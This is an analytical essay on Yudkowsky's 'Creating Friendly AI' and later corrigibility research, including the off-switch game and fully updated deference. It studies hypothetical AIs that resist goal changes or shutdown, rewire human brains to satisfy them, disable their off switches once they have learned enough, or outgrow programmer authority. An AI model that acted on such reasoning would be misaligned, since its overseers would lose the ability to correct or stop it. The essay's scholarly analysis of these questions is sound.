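# Programmer-independence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" (2001)

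## What "Creating Friendly AI" proposed and why its builders' influence mattered

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI), by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), is a near-book-length design document on how to build an artificial intelligence that stays benevolent. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it. CFAI uses "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them, even after it has become far more intelligent than they are. An obvious worry is that such an AI might carry its programmers' opinions and blind spots into a position of enormous power. Yudkowsky answered that a properly designed AI would outgrow its makers' views, a property he called programmer-independence.

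"Creating Friendly AI" states the claim most plainly in its list of frequently asked questions. There Yudkowsky considers the possibility that unconscious preconceptions have distorted the programmers' definition of Friendliness. He answers that a finished Friendly AI treats its programmers as it treats everybody else, granting them no request it would refuse from another person and believing nothing on their word that it would doubt from a stranger. The grown AI would test any preconception that had entered its beliefs when it was young, find it false and correct it, and it could read its source code and remove any preconception there. When asked who he is to decide what Friendliness is, Yudkowsky begins his reply with "Absolutely nobody!" He sees no reason for the programmers' morality to count for more than anyone else's once the AI has grown up. His model for the AI was Martin Luther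 King rather than a robot that takes orders.

Yudkowsky describes a stronger version early in the document. A perfect Friendly AI would act rightly even if one of its programmers were wrong about what acting rightly means, and a "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were wrong. He imagines a later researcher writing *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a different and better philosophy. A truly perfect AI built from the original document would redesign itself to follow the new one. Yudkowsky presents this as an ideal rather than a specification, but he adds that even a real Friendly AI should respond to what its programmers intended, including their intention that it be independent of them.

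The claim is appealing partly because much moral disagreement might turn out to be factual. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer, so an AI with the right accident figures could settle the dispute without joining either party. He concedes that he cannot think of a real controversy that is so purely factual. For real controversies, the AI would need some way to judge moral views themselves. CFAI's main proposals try to provide this by having the AI treat its own goals as uncertain and trace its programmers' judgements back to their causes. Yudkowsky regarded programmer error as nearly certain, so the design had to be able to recover from it.

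Yudkowsky wrote most of the document in under a year. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced an "open commentary" draft on 18 April 2001. The draft was about 740 kilobytes, and its table of contents already listed programmer-independence. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June. Academics were mostly unimpressed. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired article on the draft, McCullagh (2001) quoted one unnamed researcher as saying, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

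Yudkowsky, then 21, told McCullagh that the institute was working to create the Singularity as well as predict it. He used the word for the point at which technology first produces greater-than-human intelligence. CFAI's policy chapter also mentions the institute's own Friendly AI project. There was not much to the project yet. On the day the article appeared, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, told a mailing list that work on Flare, the language the institute planned for its AI, could not start until someone could run it full-time. But Yudkowsky expected to be one of the builders his theory described, so their influence was a practical problem for him as well as a philosophical one.

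### Seed AI, supergoals and subgoals

Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, an AI that understands its own code and repeatedly improves it. Each improvement leaves the AI better at making the next one. He thought the most likely course was a "hard takeoff", in which the AI goes from modest beginnings to superintelligence within weeks or even hours. The first AI to do this would potentially have nearly absolute physical power. In one route he sketches, an AI that can predict how proteins fold orders custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to bootstrap nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. Nobody would have time to fix a mistake in the AI's morality, so the first version had to be free of any error it could not recover from.

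How such a mind decides what to do depends on the distinction between supergoals and subgoals, which runs through the whole document. A supergoal is something the mind wants for its own sake. A subgoal is something it wants only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge, and believes that water wets sponges, puts the sponge in water. If it believed that fire wets sponges, it would have the same supergoal but a different subgoal, and would set the sponge on fire.

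He also gives a numerical example in which goal A has a net desirability of 14.81 and event E has an 83 per cent chance of bringing A about. E's desirability comes entirely from A, so it is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If A's desirability falls to 10.06, E's falls to 8.35.

### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky used the term Transition Guide for the superhuman AI that would result if the seed AI turned out Friendly. It would develop the most dangerous technologies safely and see humanity through to whatever came next. He saw no good reason for it to avoid acquiring power. He argued that people fear concentrated power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that a designed mind need not share the tendency. It could possess absolute physical power and still never use it in a way anyone would find obnoxious. He made this conclusion strictly conditional on the premise that only humans are corruptible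 by power.

The Transition Guide might then build, or turn itself into, a "Sysop", a single superintelligence that would underlie all the matter in the solar system as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer. People could do as they pleased within their own portion of matter. Killing, hurting or altering someone else without permission would be impossible, in roughly the way that violating conservation of momentum is. For example, someone who tried to turn his own property into a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house would get an error message.

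Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop would begin by sweeping the Earth with microscopic machines and offering every living person a choice. They could upload, moving their minds into computing hardware, and take a six-billionth share of the solar system, since there were about six billion people at the time. Or they could stay on Earth, permanently or while they decided. Money would make no difference, since a superintelligence with nanotechnology has no use for it. To stop people from copying themselves into poverty, he suggested dividing the solar system's matter once, among those alive at the Singularity, and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough of it to live on.

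Yudkowsky argues for one Sysop rather than many by contrasting it with the world of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded humans live in numerous independent "polises", each with its own operating system, yet never go to war.

In his first argument, he supposes that each seed AI founds its own polis on reaching superhuman intelligence, so that people can choose the definition of Friendliness they prefer. New AIs keep arriving. Most are good, but each has some chance of being an aggressor, and eventually one will be. A superintelligent aggressor overwhelms everyone not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences, and after that there are no more arrivals. He compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The arithmetic holds if the chances are independent and do not shrink. At one per cent per arrival, the odds of getting through 300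 arrivals without an aggressor are about five per cent. The established polises could improve those odds by vetting newcomers, but they would then be doing much of a Sysop's job.

The second argument assumes instead that, at the limit of technology, defence beats attack, so neither an aggressor nor a rescuer can break into a polis. A ruling class could then create trillions of sentient beings and torture them, and nobody outside could stop it. Yudkowsky thought this problem even worse than war. He did not claim to know whether attack or defence would win, and because he had an argument for each case, he did not need to. A Sysop would allow separate communities, each with its own "skin" on top of the common system, but would intervene if one of them tried to create and abuse a mind. Unlike the first argument, this one needs the moral premise that stopping torture inside a polis justifies overriding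 the polis's independence.

Some readers of the mailing lists where Yudkowsky tried out these ideas were not reassured. In May 2001, Samantha Atkins wrote that many people were uncomfortable with a Sysop coming to save everyone. Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: making microsingularities* that going slowly would not help, because if every Friendly AI agreed to wait, somebody would eventually produce an unfriendly one that refused.

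Anders Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, objected to the step from these dangers to a single guardian. He argued that no finite computation can establish whether some threats are dangerous (they are probably undecidable), so a Sysop would have to let them through or confine everyone to the region it could check. Keeping watch would also take about as much information processing as the whole of society does, and would take more as society grew. Sandberg preferred a world in which disasters happen and countermeasures evolve to meet them, though he admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse. That approach offers little defence against an aggressor that wins in one move. His point about undecidable threats is stronger. It limits what a Sysop could guarantee, though it doesn't show that independent polises would be any safer.

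### Who decides whether there is a Sysop

Yudkowsky insisted that the choice of whether to have a Sysop did not belong to him or any other programmer. The AI's supergoal is Friendliness, and the Sysop Scenario is subgoal content, so a Sysop is desirable only if the AI predicts that it will serve Friendliness. There would be no reason to have one if independent polises would produce neither aggressors nor torture, or if a Sysop would not prevent them.

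Yudkowsky had said the same before the draft was out. In March 2001, Jim Fehlinger worried on the list that a Sysop might go wrong after a very long time in charge, unless someone had programmed it to shut down. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, replied that nobody would program a Sysop; a Friendly superintelligence would decide to act as one, and under enough strain it would reject the arrangement and stop. That December, in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, he still called the scenario a prediction and not a decision, although elsewhere in the thread Yudkowsky (2001) told readers to consider it junked.

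The programmers do not choose the Sysop, but they build the AI that does, and that AI judges predicted outcomes only by its own standards. If its supergoals were slightly wrong, it would judge the Sysop's results by those same supergoals and could well be satisfied with them.

Yudkowsky lists several statements that would oblige a Friendly AI to leave many independent civilisations in place. He calls them all factual, but some are partly or wholly moral. Whether anyone can trust a single entity with power may be a question of fact, but the statement that imposing any one underlying moral rule is unacceptable is a moral claim. He also lists the statement that the frustration of people who hate Sysops would outweigh the frustration of people in torture polises. An AI might be able to measure both, but it could not learn from those measurements how much annoyance in one person balances agony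 in another. It would need weights to compare them, and the first version of those weights comes from the programmers.

The starting content was Yudkowsky's own. CFAI assumes "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI prevents involuntary pain, death and alteration and otherwise tries to give people what they ask for. Even this leaves much open. In *Diaspora*, the polis forbids intervention without consent, so a citizen can sink into madness and be too damaged to consent to help. Yudkowsky reprints the passage and inserts his own questions, including whether the citizen could have authorised help in advance, but another programmer might have left the passage unquestioned.

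Yudkowsky would have accepted most of this. He called such descriptions of Friendliness interim results and expected the mature AI to revise them. The defence therefore rests on the AI's ability to correct its supergoals as well as its predictions. He valued the Sysop Scenario partly because it showed clearly that the more power an AI has, the more it matters that its Friendliness is right.

### Hibbard's objection

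Yudkowsky did not rely on governments to protect against bad builders. He argued in CFAI that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers and were more likely than a committee to get Friendliness right. He expected legislators to favor unbreakable prohibitions like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and he doubted that any law could be both verifiable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI.

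Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called this a fundamental error. Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that the researchers' good intentions would hardly matter, because corporations and governments would own the largest machines. Corporations would build AIs to seek profit, and governments would build them to seek political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could make AIs serve everyone.

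The next day Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, "There is nothing to fight over." He feared accidents more than greed. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any chosen set of values would also know how to give it a set that fairly represented humanity, and that people without this knowledge would get an AI that did something they hadn't intended, which would kill them and everyone else. He also rejected six assumptions he found behind Hibbard's politics, including that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that there will be no hard takeoff, and that an official could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe.

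This shows at most that a competent builder could choose fair values. Yudkowsky's argument that such a builder would choose them relied on a belief about character. He found it hard to imagine anyone mastering the art and then using it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard (2003), in a reply under the same title, did not share this belief. He wrote that an AI built to maximise profit might empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and that government workers already regulated nuclear plants without anyone supposing the task was simple.

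Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft in the same thread on 29 May. It would require any learning machine at or above a threshold speed (he guessed 10^15 operations per second) to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. In the strictest version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines.

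The draft met the demand to be specific, but it let a panel of experts choose the AI's first values, which is another form of dependence on the builders. CFAI's glossary had also already described a way the draft's approach could fail, since a system whose highest aim is to satisfy people can achieve that aim by altering their brains.

Hibbard (2005) complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the institute's newer theory still discounted politics before the Singularity. The following May, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI first and have it take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know what besides government action would enforce the design. CFAI's own scenario is close to the first possibility, except that the AI would not answer to anyone at the institute, and how far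 that exception holds depends on how strong the case for programmer-independence is.

Hibbard's 2003 critique also made a technical objection. He pointed out that the institute's guidelines told the AI to learn its supergoals using words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", but left the programmers or the AI to define them, so a wealthy organisation could choose definitions that suited it. Yudkowsky granted that CFAI was "confessedly incomplete" and that a finished theory would need to specify how to teach the AI. He also said that a young Friendly AI should not be acting in the real world at all. If it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because he would trust a programmer more than an infant AI. He claimed independence for the grown AI, which would rely on its programmers' judgement until it matured.

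## How the AI was meant to find and correct its programmers' mistakes

Any AI that plans can correct a mistaken subgoal when it learns more, and a seed AI can also repair its own code. Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to go further and correct errors in its supergoals, the structure of its goal system and the philosophy behind both. CFAI proposes three layers for this, each of which catches mistakes the one before it would miss.

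Yudkowsky uses four short imaginary conversations to show why the AI needs ways to correct its programmers' mistakes. In each, a programmer tells the AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first, the programmer protests that he meant something else. The AI answers that revising its goals would make the copies less likely, and carries on.

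In the second scenario, the programmers have tried making the AI's highest goal the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. The AI drops the copying plan and offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. When he objects, it agrees that he is dissatisfied and points out that he soon won't be. The third AI accepts that he probably knows better now than when he gave the order and agrees to change its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest.

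Only the fourth AI checks first. It remembers having got its goals wrong before, and reasons that a ten-second delay does much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake. It has had extra preparation, including "wisdom tournaments", exercises in which it works out how it would have coped with a problem if part of its design had been missing.

### Treating supergoals as uncertain

An AI that is certain of its goals will logically resist almost any change to them. Suppose it has three supergoals and a programmer wants to delete one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it refuses but only two if it agrees. By its current goals, refusing therefore scores 3 out of 3, while agreeing scores 2 out of 3.

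Yudkowsky's remedy was external reference semantics, in which the AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about what Friendliness is. He wanted the AI to aim at the real thing that its description of Friendliness approximates, so that it could accept a better description without being free to invent one. If it aimed instead at "whatever my concept of Friendliness contains", it could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. Aiming at a fixed description would remove the reason to cheat, but the AI would then also resist its programmers' improvements.

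The AI's doubt about its description of Friendliness gives it a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually affects every option equally, so it doesn't change which one the AI should choose. It does matter when one option would prevent the AI from learning more. For example, an AI unsure which of two accounts of Friendliness is right might have a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90 per cent chance if it asks its programmers.

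Yudkowsky uses an example to show how much weight the AI should give a programmer's statement. The AI starts out 90 per cent sure that some action X is Friendly. He represents this as 100,000 possible worlds, with X Friendly in 90,000 of them, and divides the worlds by what the programmer says.

| Programmer's response | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | AI's new probability that X is Friendly |
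|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Silence | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |

If a programmer says "X is unFriendly", the AI becomes 99.90 per cent sure that X is unFriendly, even though it initially believed strongly that X was Friendly. If the programmer says nothing, the AI becomes slightly more confident that X is Friendly, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

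The figures assume that the programmer wrongly approves only one in every hundred unFriendly actions. A programmer with a blind spot about X would approve it whether or not it was Friendly, and an AI using this table would still become 99.86 per cent sure that X was Friendly. At first, the AI has little evidence of the programmers' reliability except what they say themselves.

Yudkowsky also warned against simply attaching probabilities to supergoals. If a message always raises the "probability" of a goal, the AI may pursue the message, much as the second AI pursued satisfaction. He remarked that calling the number a probability "doesn't make it one"; it would then measure only how strongly the AI wants something.

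### Tracing judgements back to their causes

To notice a blind spot, the AI needs its own expectations about what its programmers should say. Yudkowsky's smallest example is a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. After some four thousand such statements, they tell it with 0.001 per cent confidence that vehicle 4,145 should travel at 39. If the AI believes that its goals have any regularity, it will still think 40 more likely. He called this a "tiny, tiny amount of programmer independence", and noted that the independence was only from further instructions, since the AI's expectation came entirely from earlier ones.

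To go further, the AI has to learn why its programmers judge as they do. Yudkowsky called the causes of moral judgements "shapers". They include moral principles, such as the belief that all people count equally, and deeper causes, such as the expectation that any exception needs a reason. Shapers can also support or discredit one another, so an AI that has learned to distrust rationalisation can discount a principle that depends on it.

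Suppose someone proposes that requests from "Pfolk", people whose surnames end in "p", should count for half as much as anyone else's. Most people would immediately reject this because they see no reason for it. The proposer says that living among Pfolk who count equally would cause her anguish, and they answer that everyone counts equally. She then claims that Pfolk are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances and deserve what they get.

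In her last argument, she accepts that special treatment needs a special reason, but she relies on a factual claim that is probably false. An AI that understood this could keep the principle, correct the claim about mime and conclude that Pfolk deserve equal treatment. Yudkowsky intended the AI to correct its programmers' errors in the same way. It would work out which shaper and which false belief had produced a moral statement, adopt the shaper, correct the belief and derive the conclusion again.

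The procedure works well here because the mistake is factual. If the mime figure were right, consistency would require only that any penalty apply to all mimes, whatever their surnames. Whether mimes deserve a penalty would depend on other shapers, and the AI gets its first shapers from its programmers.

Programmers often can't explain their judgements, so Yudkowsky provided "anchors". A programmer might say that something is wrong while admitting that she may not know all the reasons. The AI would treat her statement as a pointer to whatever was going on in her mind. It could question her, reason from what it knew about people or, once superintelligent, scan her brain without harming it. If her stated reason was fallacious, the AI would look for a better one before giving up the judgement. But a nervous programmer couldn't protect every rule by anchoring it, because the AI would trace all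 the anchors back to her nervousness and discount them together if it had grounds to think the nervousness mistaken.

Yudkowsky expected a young AI to be bad at this kind of philosophy. He thought its guesses about shapers might still be useless when a hard takeoff first became possible. Shapers are therefore weakest as a safeguard early on, when the AI depends most on its programmers.

### Correcting the design itself

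An AI that judged everything by its shapers might never discover that the idea of shapers was itself a mistake. Causal validity semantics, the third layer, is meant to catch such errors. The AI sees its goals and code as the product of what its makers were trying to do, and looks for mistakes made along the way.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI typing the word "friendly". It types "f" and "r", and then some stray cause inserts a "q". The AI might check whether "frqendly" is an improvement, but without a reason to think so, it deletes the "q" and carries on as planned. He wanted the AI to treat flaws in itself the same way, whether they came from a programmer's typing error, a flipped bit or a design that didn't work as its designer had pictured.

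This rests on what Yudkowsky called the rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." A flipped bit that changes a supergoal has no more authority than the radiation that flipped it. For the change to do lasting harm, the AI would have to decide that the radiation was a good source of goals. The rule also applies when an AI suspects that humans were so wrong about its purpose that it should find one without them. Its purpose came from humans, so a doubt deep enough to discredit them would discredit the AI too. Yudkowsky admitted that this doesn't prove an AI should serve a human purpose, and that the rule leaves the first valid cause unexplained.

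With this layer, the programmers could even tell the AI that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and ideally it would rewrite itself accordingly. The third AI in the conversations already reasons this way, which is why it accepts correction, but it acts before anyone can correct it.

In June 2002, Yudkowsky posted a longer sample conversation to a mailing list and said that CFAI should have included something like it. The programmer tells an AI called Aileen that the programmers' horror in the earlier conversations is a sign that they designed the AI badly, but that Aileen isn't supposed to minimise horror itself. Selfish programmers might be horrified to find that their AI has become an altruist and won't make them kings of the world, and in that case the AI would be right. Aileen asks how to tell the two cases apart. The programmer answers that the selfish programmers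 would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while programmers horrified by a badly designed AI would not.

Aileen then objects that she can memorise the rule, but if her foundations were wrong she would probably still see herself as correct and override it. The programmer first suggests that she treat every statement as slightly uncertain, but she finds that this barely helps, because general doubt gives her no particular reason to side with the programmers. He then points out that going along with mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error, while refusing correct ones is not. This persuades her, and she also concludes that if, to win her agreement, the programmers start contradicting their earlier advice on recognising mistakes, they are more likely to be wrong.

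The advice is sensible for a young AI that does little in the world. It is weaker when mistaken programmers ask for something irreversible, such as starting a hard takeoff, because agreeing with them could be the unrecoverable error. Yudkowsky also wrote both sides of the conversation, so it illustrates the understanding he wanted an AI to have but does not show how to produce it. He was nevertheless "tentatively ready" to call CFAI "structurally inescapable", because he thought the AI should be able to recognise any failure of the design he could imagine as wrong.

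### Catching the programmers in a lie

Yudkowsky used the term "philosophical crisis" for a discovery that undermines much of the AI's basic outlook. His example is an AI catching its programmers in a lie.

Honest mistakes are much less dangerous. If the programmers claim 99 per cent confidence in each of a hundred statements and only 95 turn out to be true, the AI can learn to treat their "99 per cent" as 95 per cent. Their mistake on one subject also needn't make the AI doubt the methods they taught it for finding mistakes, as long as the mistake and the methods have separate causes.

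Someone who lies to the AI about its purpose also has a motive to lie about anything that might expose the deception, including how to detect errors and whether to trust programmers. The AI therefore has to suspect everything that person gave it, including all of its source code.

The programmers can't restore the AI's trust by promising that they are trustworthy, because liars would make the same promise. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that they are liars. If honest and dishonest programmers are equally likely to say "you can trust us", hearing it leaves the chance at 5 per cent, however often they repeat it. Writing the assurance into the AI's code doesn't help either, since a seed AI will eventually realise who wrote the code. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can force an intelligent AI to trust them absolutely, and that programmers must therefore tell it the truth.

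How much the AI could recover would depend on what it had learned from other sources. If the Singularity Institute had played no part in the lie, for example, the AI might still regard CFAI as fairly reliable and use it to work out how honest programmers would have built it. Yudkowsky hoped that causal validity semantics, practice in wisdom tournaments and sheer intelligence would let it recover. They might be enough if the lie concerned only one part of its goals, but if the liars had also supplied its idea of what an honest programmer would want, the AI would have little left to check their claims against.

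### Pointing the AI at the right thing

An AI can be uncertain about its goals and still be looking for the wrong thing. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, made this objection to goal uncertainty in general. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down.

"Corrigibility" (2015) describes an AI that is told to maximise the "internal satisfaction" of all humans but doesn't know what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to be able to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. Instead, the AI is eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty covers only what satisfies humans, whereas the programmers' mistake was telling it to maximise satisfaction at all. This AI closely resembles the second AI in CFAI, which Yudkowsky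 had used fourteen years earlier to argue that the structure of a goal system matters.

CFAI would reply that the AI should treat the question as open to correction too, since a badly chosen question also departs from what its makers intended. But something in the AI has to decide what they intended and which departures count as errors. If the programmers get that part wrong, the AI will look for errors using a faulty standard. Soares and colleagues wrote that nobody was close to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed in this deeper sense.

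### When the AI has learned enough

In a later essay on the problem of fully updated deference, Yudkowsky raised a related objection about what happens once the AI has finished learning. He considered an AI that lets people shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it doesn't. He argued that it would usually do better to stay on, learn what they know and then pursue the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down now.

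*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People tell it that it can't be sure of the colour, so it should let them take over. The AI asks them what the colour is, learns that it is red, and no longer needs them.

The best-known defence of goal uncertainty comes from the research group of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

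Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, waiting for her is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9 on average, because she stops the plan whenever it would hurt her, so the robot prefers to leave the switch alone. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, and any chance of her stopping it by mistake would be a reason to disable the switch. Disabling the switch is sometimes sensible. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

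Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged as an important limitation that the robot in their game can learn about its goal only from the human's use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide, which is a simple case of the problem of updated deference. In the example above, a robot that could discover the plan's value for itself without reducing its payoff would also get 9. If the human wrongly stopped one good plan in ten, waiting for her would be worth only 8.1, and the robot would do better without the switch.

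Russell defended the approach in comments published with *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He said the paperclip AI could be so badly wrong only if its designers had given every better theory of human values a probability of zero. An AI that started with a broad range of theories would act cautiously and keep asking. Even if it settled on values that were 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone.

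Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. He expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write to leave the AI with values far from human ones. Russell's reply is convincing for small errors, provided that a small error in the AI's values does people only a little harm. It doesn't help with a rule that goes badly wrong, which is when people would most need the off switch.

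Later work has mostly made the conditions for deference more precise. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot will never disable its off switch if the human is fully rational, and that if the human is less rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the original result assumes an AI that is already trying to serve a human's goals, and getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real AIs will more often have settled goals than uncertain ones, but concedes that training might make deference stable.

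Thorstad (2026) is less pessimistic in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He argues that even if staying on serves one of an AI's goals, it may conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences, so the AI won't necessarily resist being shut down. This helps if programmers can give the AI the right form of that respect, which is again the problem of giving it the right goals.

*Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* don't cite CFAI, and neither Yudkowsky's essay nor the 2022 exchange mentions it. But CFAI had already proposed that an AI should treat its programmers' corrections as evidence about an uncertain goal. Under its design, this deference would end once the AI had grown up, because the AI would then give its programmers no special authority. The later objection is therefore most serious for an AI that outgrows its programmers while its values are still wrong. Aileen's rule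 of trusting her programmers a little longer than seems necessary would delay the end of her deference, but it relies on her to judge when she has grown up.

Some researchers now treat keeping an AI correctable as a separate problem from giving it the right values. Nayebi (2026) treats corrigibility as a narrower target than specifying all of human value. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier framework of Nayebi's provably meets the criteria for corrigibility without making the AI uncertain about what people want. Such an AI would stay open to correction even after it became certain about human values, whereas CFAI's mature AI would accept a correction only if it agreed it had made a mistake.

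## Renormalization and the claim that different programmers would get the same AI

CFAI's rule that an effect can't have more validity than its cause lets an AI dismiss a change caused by a flipped bit, but it causes trouble when the AI traces its goals back far enough. Those goals came from its programmers, whose values came from evolution and culture, and evolution began with chemistry. Nobody thinks a self-replicating molecule had valid goals. Yudkowsky accepted that if anything is valid now, an invalid cause must at some point have had a valid effect, which the rule forbids.

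Yudkowsky responded that the rule defeats itself when an AI applies it to everything, because abolishing every reason for preferring one thing to another also abolishes the reason for applying the rule. The AI might therefore use the rule only to correct errors it can definitely identify, or accept that valid goals arose somewhere from causes that had no validity. He didn't choose firmly between these options and wrote that he was "still slightly shaky on this part". The argument is a good reason to limit the rule, but it doesn't show where the limit should fall.

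### Judging the parts by the whole

An objective morality would end the regress. Yudkowsky defined this as a set of moral claims that are provable facts, rest on no earlier moral claims, and would persuade even a mind without preferences through thought alone. He believed that such a morality probably didn't exist, but he wanted the AI to be able to cope if it did. He also rejected moral relativism, which he defined as the view that supergoals lack coherence and cannot be made to converge.

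CFAI relies instead on renormalization, in which, in Yudkowsky's words, "the whole passes judgement on the parts" and on the history that produced them. The AI checks whether everything else it believes supports keeping a given principle, or the result of an event that shaped the AI. If a programmer had slipped in the rule against Pfolk, the AI would find no support for it in its other principles and several things against it, so it would remove the rule. Yudkowsky expected the deepest principles to survive because each would have support from the others. Philosophers use a similar method, called reflective equilibrium, when they adjust general principles and particular judgements until the two fit.

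Renormalization couldn't help an AI that had lost its whole Friendly philosophy, because the AI couldn't rebuild that philosophy from the bare fact that some programmers had once typed certain things. Yudkowsky hoped that the AI would then shut down in an orderly way, as its programmers would have prepared it to do.

An AI that uses its principles to approve its principles seems to be arguing in a circle, and CFAI strongly criticizes circular arguments elsewhere. Yudkowsky answers that circular dependency is acceptable but circular logic is not. In circular logic, a claim supports itself with its own content, and a rival claim could do the same. "Obey Alice, because Alice says so" is no better supported than "Obey Bob, because Bob says so." In a circular dependency, different principles support one another. For example, a mind might value evidence because it distrusts self-serving beliefs,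 and distrust self-serving beliefs because the evidence shows that they are often false.

The distinction is real and settles Alice's case, but it helps less when two large bodies of principle each pass their own test. A careful utilitarian, who judges acts by total welfare, and a careful believer in individual rights can both revise their views for years without coming to agree. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a sufficiently complex set of principles would notice any arbitrary addition to them. But complexity also gives a mind more ways to defend an error it already has. He concluded that a renormalizing AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but in April 2001 he described this conclusion as recent and "still very tentative".

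In May 2003 Hibbard made a related objection on a mailing list, replying to a reader who liked the idea of an AI that could work out its values afresh. He argued that values can only come from other values, so an AI choosing between value systems needs base values by which to compare their results. CFAI already largely accepts this. It proposes that the AI start out believing that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad, and Yudkowsky remarks that it shouldn't matter where this belief comes from. Renormalization therefore needs some values to start from, and programmer-independence depends on whether different starting values lead to the same final values.

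### What the AI's morality was supposed to rest on

Yudkowsky divides a human mind into three layers. The panhuman layer is the complex mental machinery that evolution gave to nearly everyone; he estimates that at least 99 per cent of people have any given piece of it. The Gaussian layer covers how much of each ability or emotion a person has, which usually follows a bell curve. The personality layer holds beliefs, ideas and everything else particular to the person. An AI is programmer-independent if its moral principles ultimately rest on the first two layers and take nothing from its programmers' personality layers.

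Yudkowsky proposed superposing the preferences of billions of people to get one morality. Each person's preference forms a cloud in the space of possible outcomes, densest around the outcomes that satisfy it best. If the AI overlays everyone's clouds, it should get a slightly larger cloud that still has a clear centre. For abilities that were good according to its principles, the AI would instead aim for the top of the human bell curve or well beyond. It would consult the human range only where the right level of an ability was a matter of balance.

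Yudkowsky argued that selfish aims should cancel out, because if six billion people each want the most for themselves, each aim has only one supporter. The wish that everyone be treated fairly is the same whoever holds it, so even if it is weak in each person, it adds up across the species. He compared selfish aims to ordinary light and the shared wish to a laser.

Individual selfishness cancels out in this way. Favouritism towards a group cancels only if the groups are about the same size, since a 60-40 split would leave a net bias against the smaller group. A bias that all humans share, such as caring more about humans than about other animals, wouldn't cancel at all. CFAI's partial answer is that the AI could move from human altruism to the altruism of minds in general if it found a difference between them and judged the move valid. But it would have to reach that judgement by renormalization,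 because adding up human preferences would preserve the bias.

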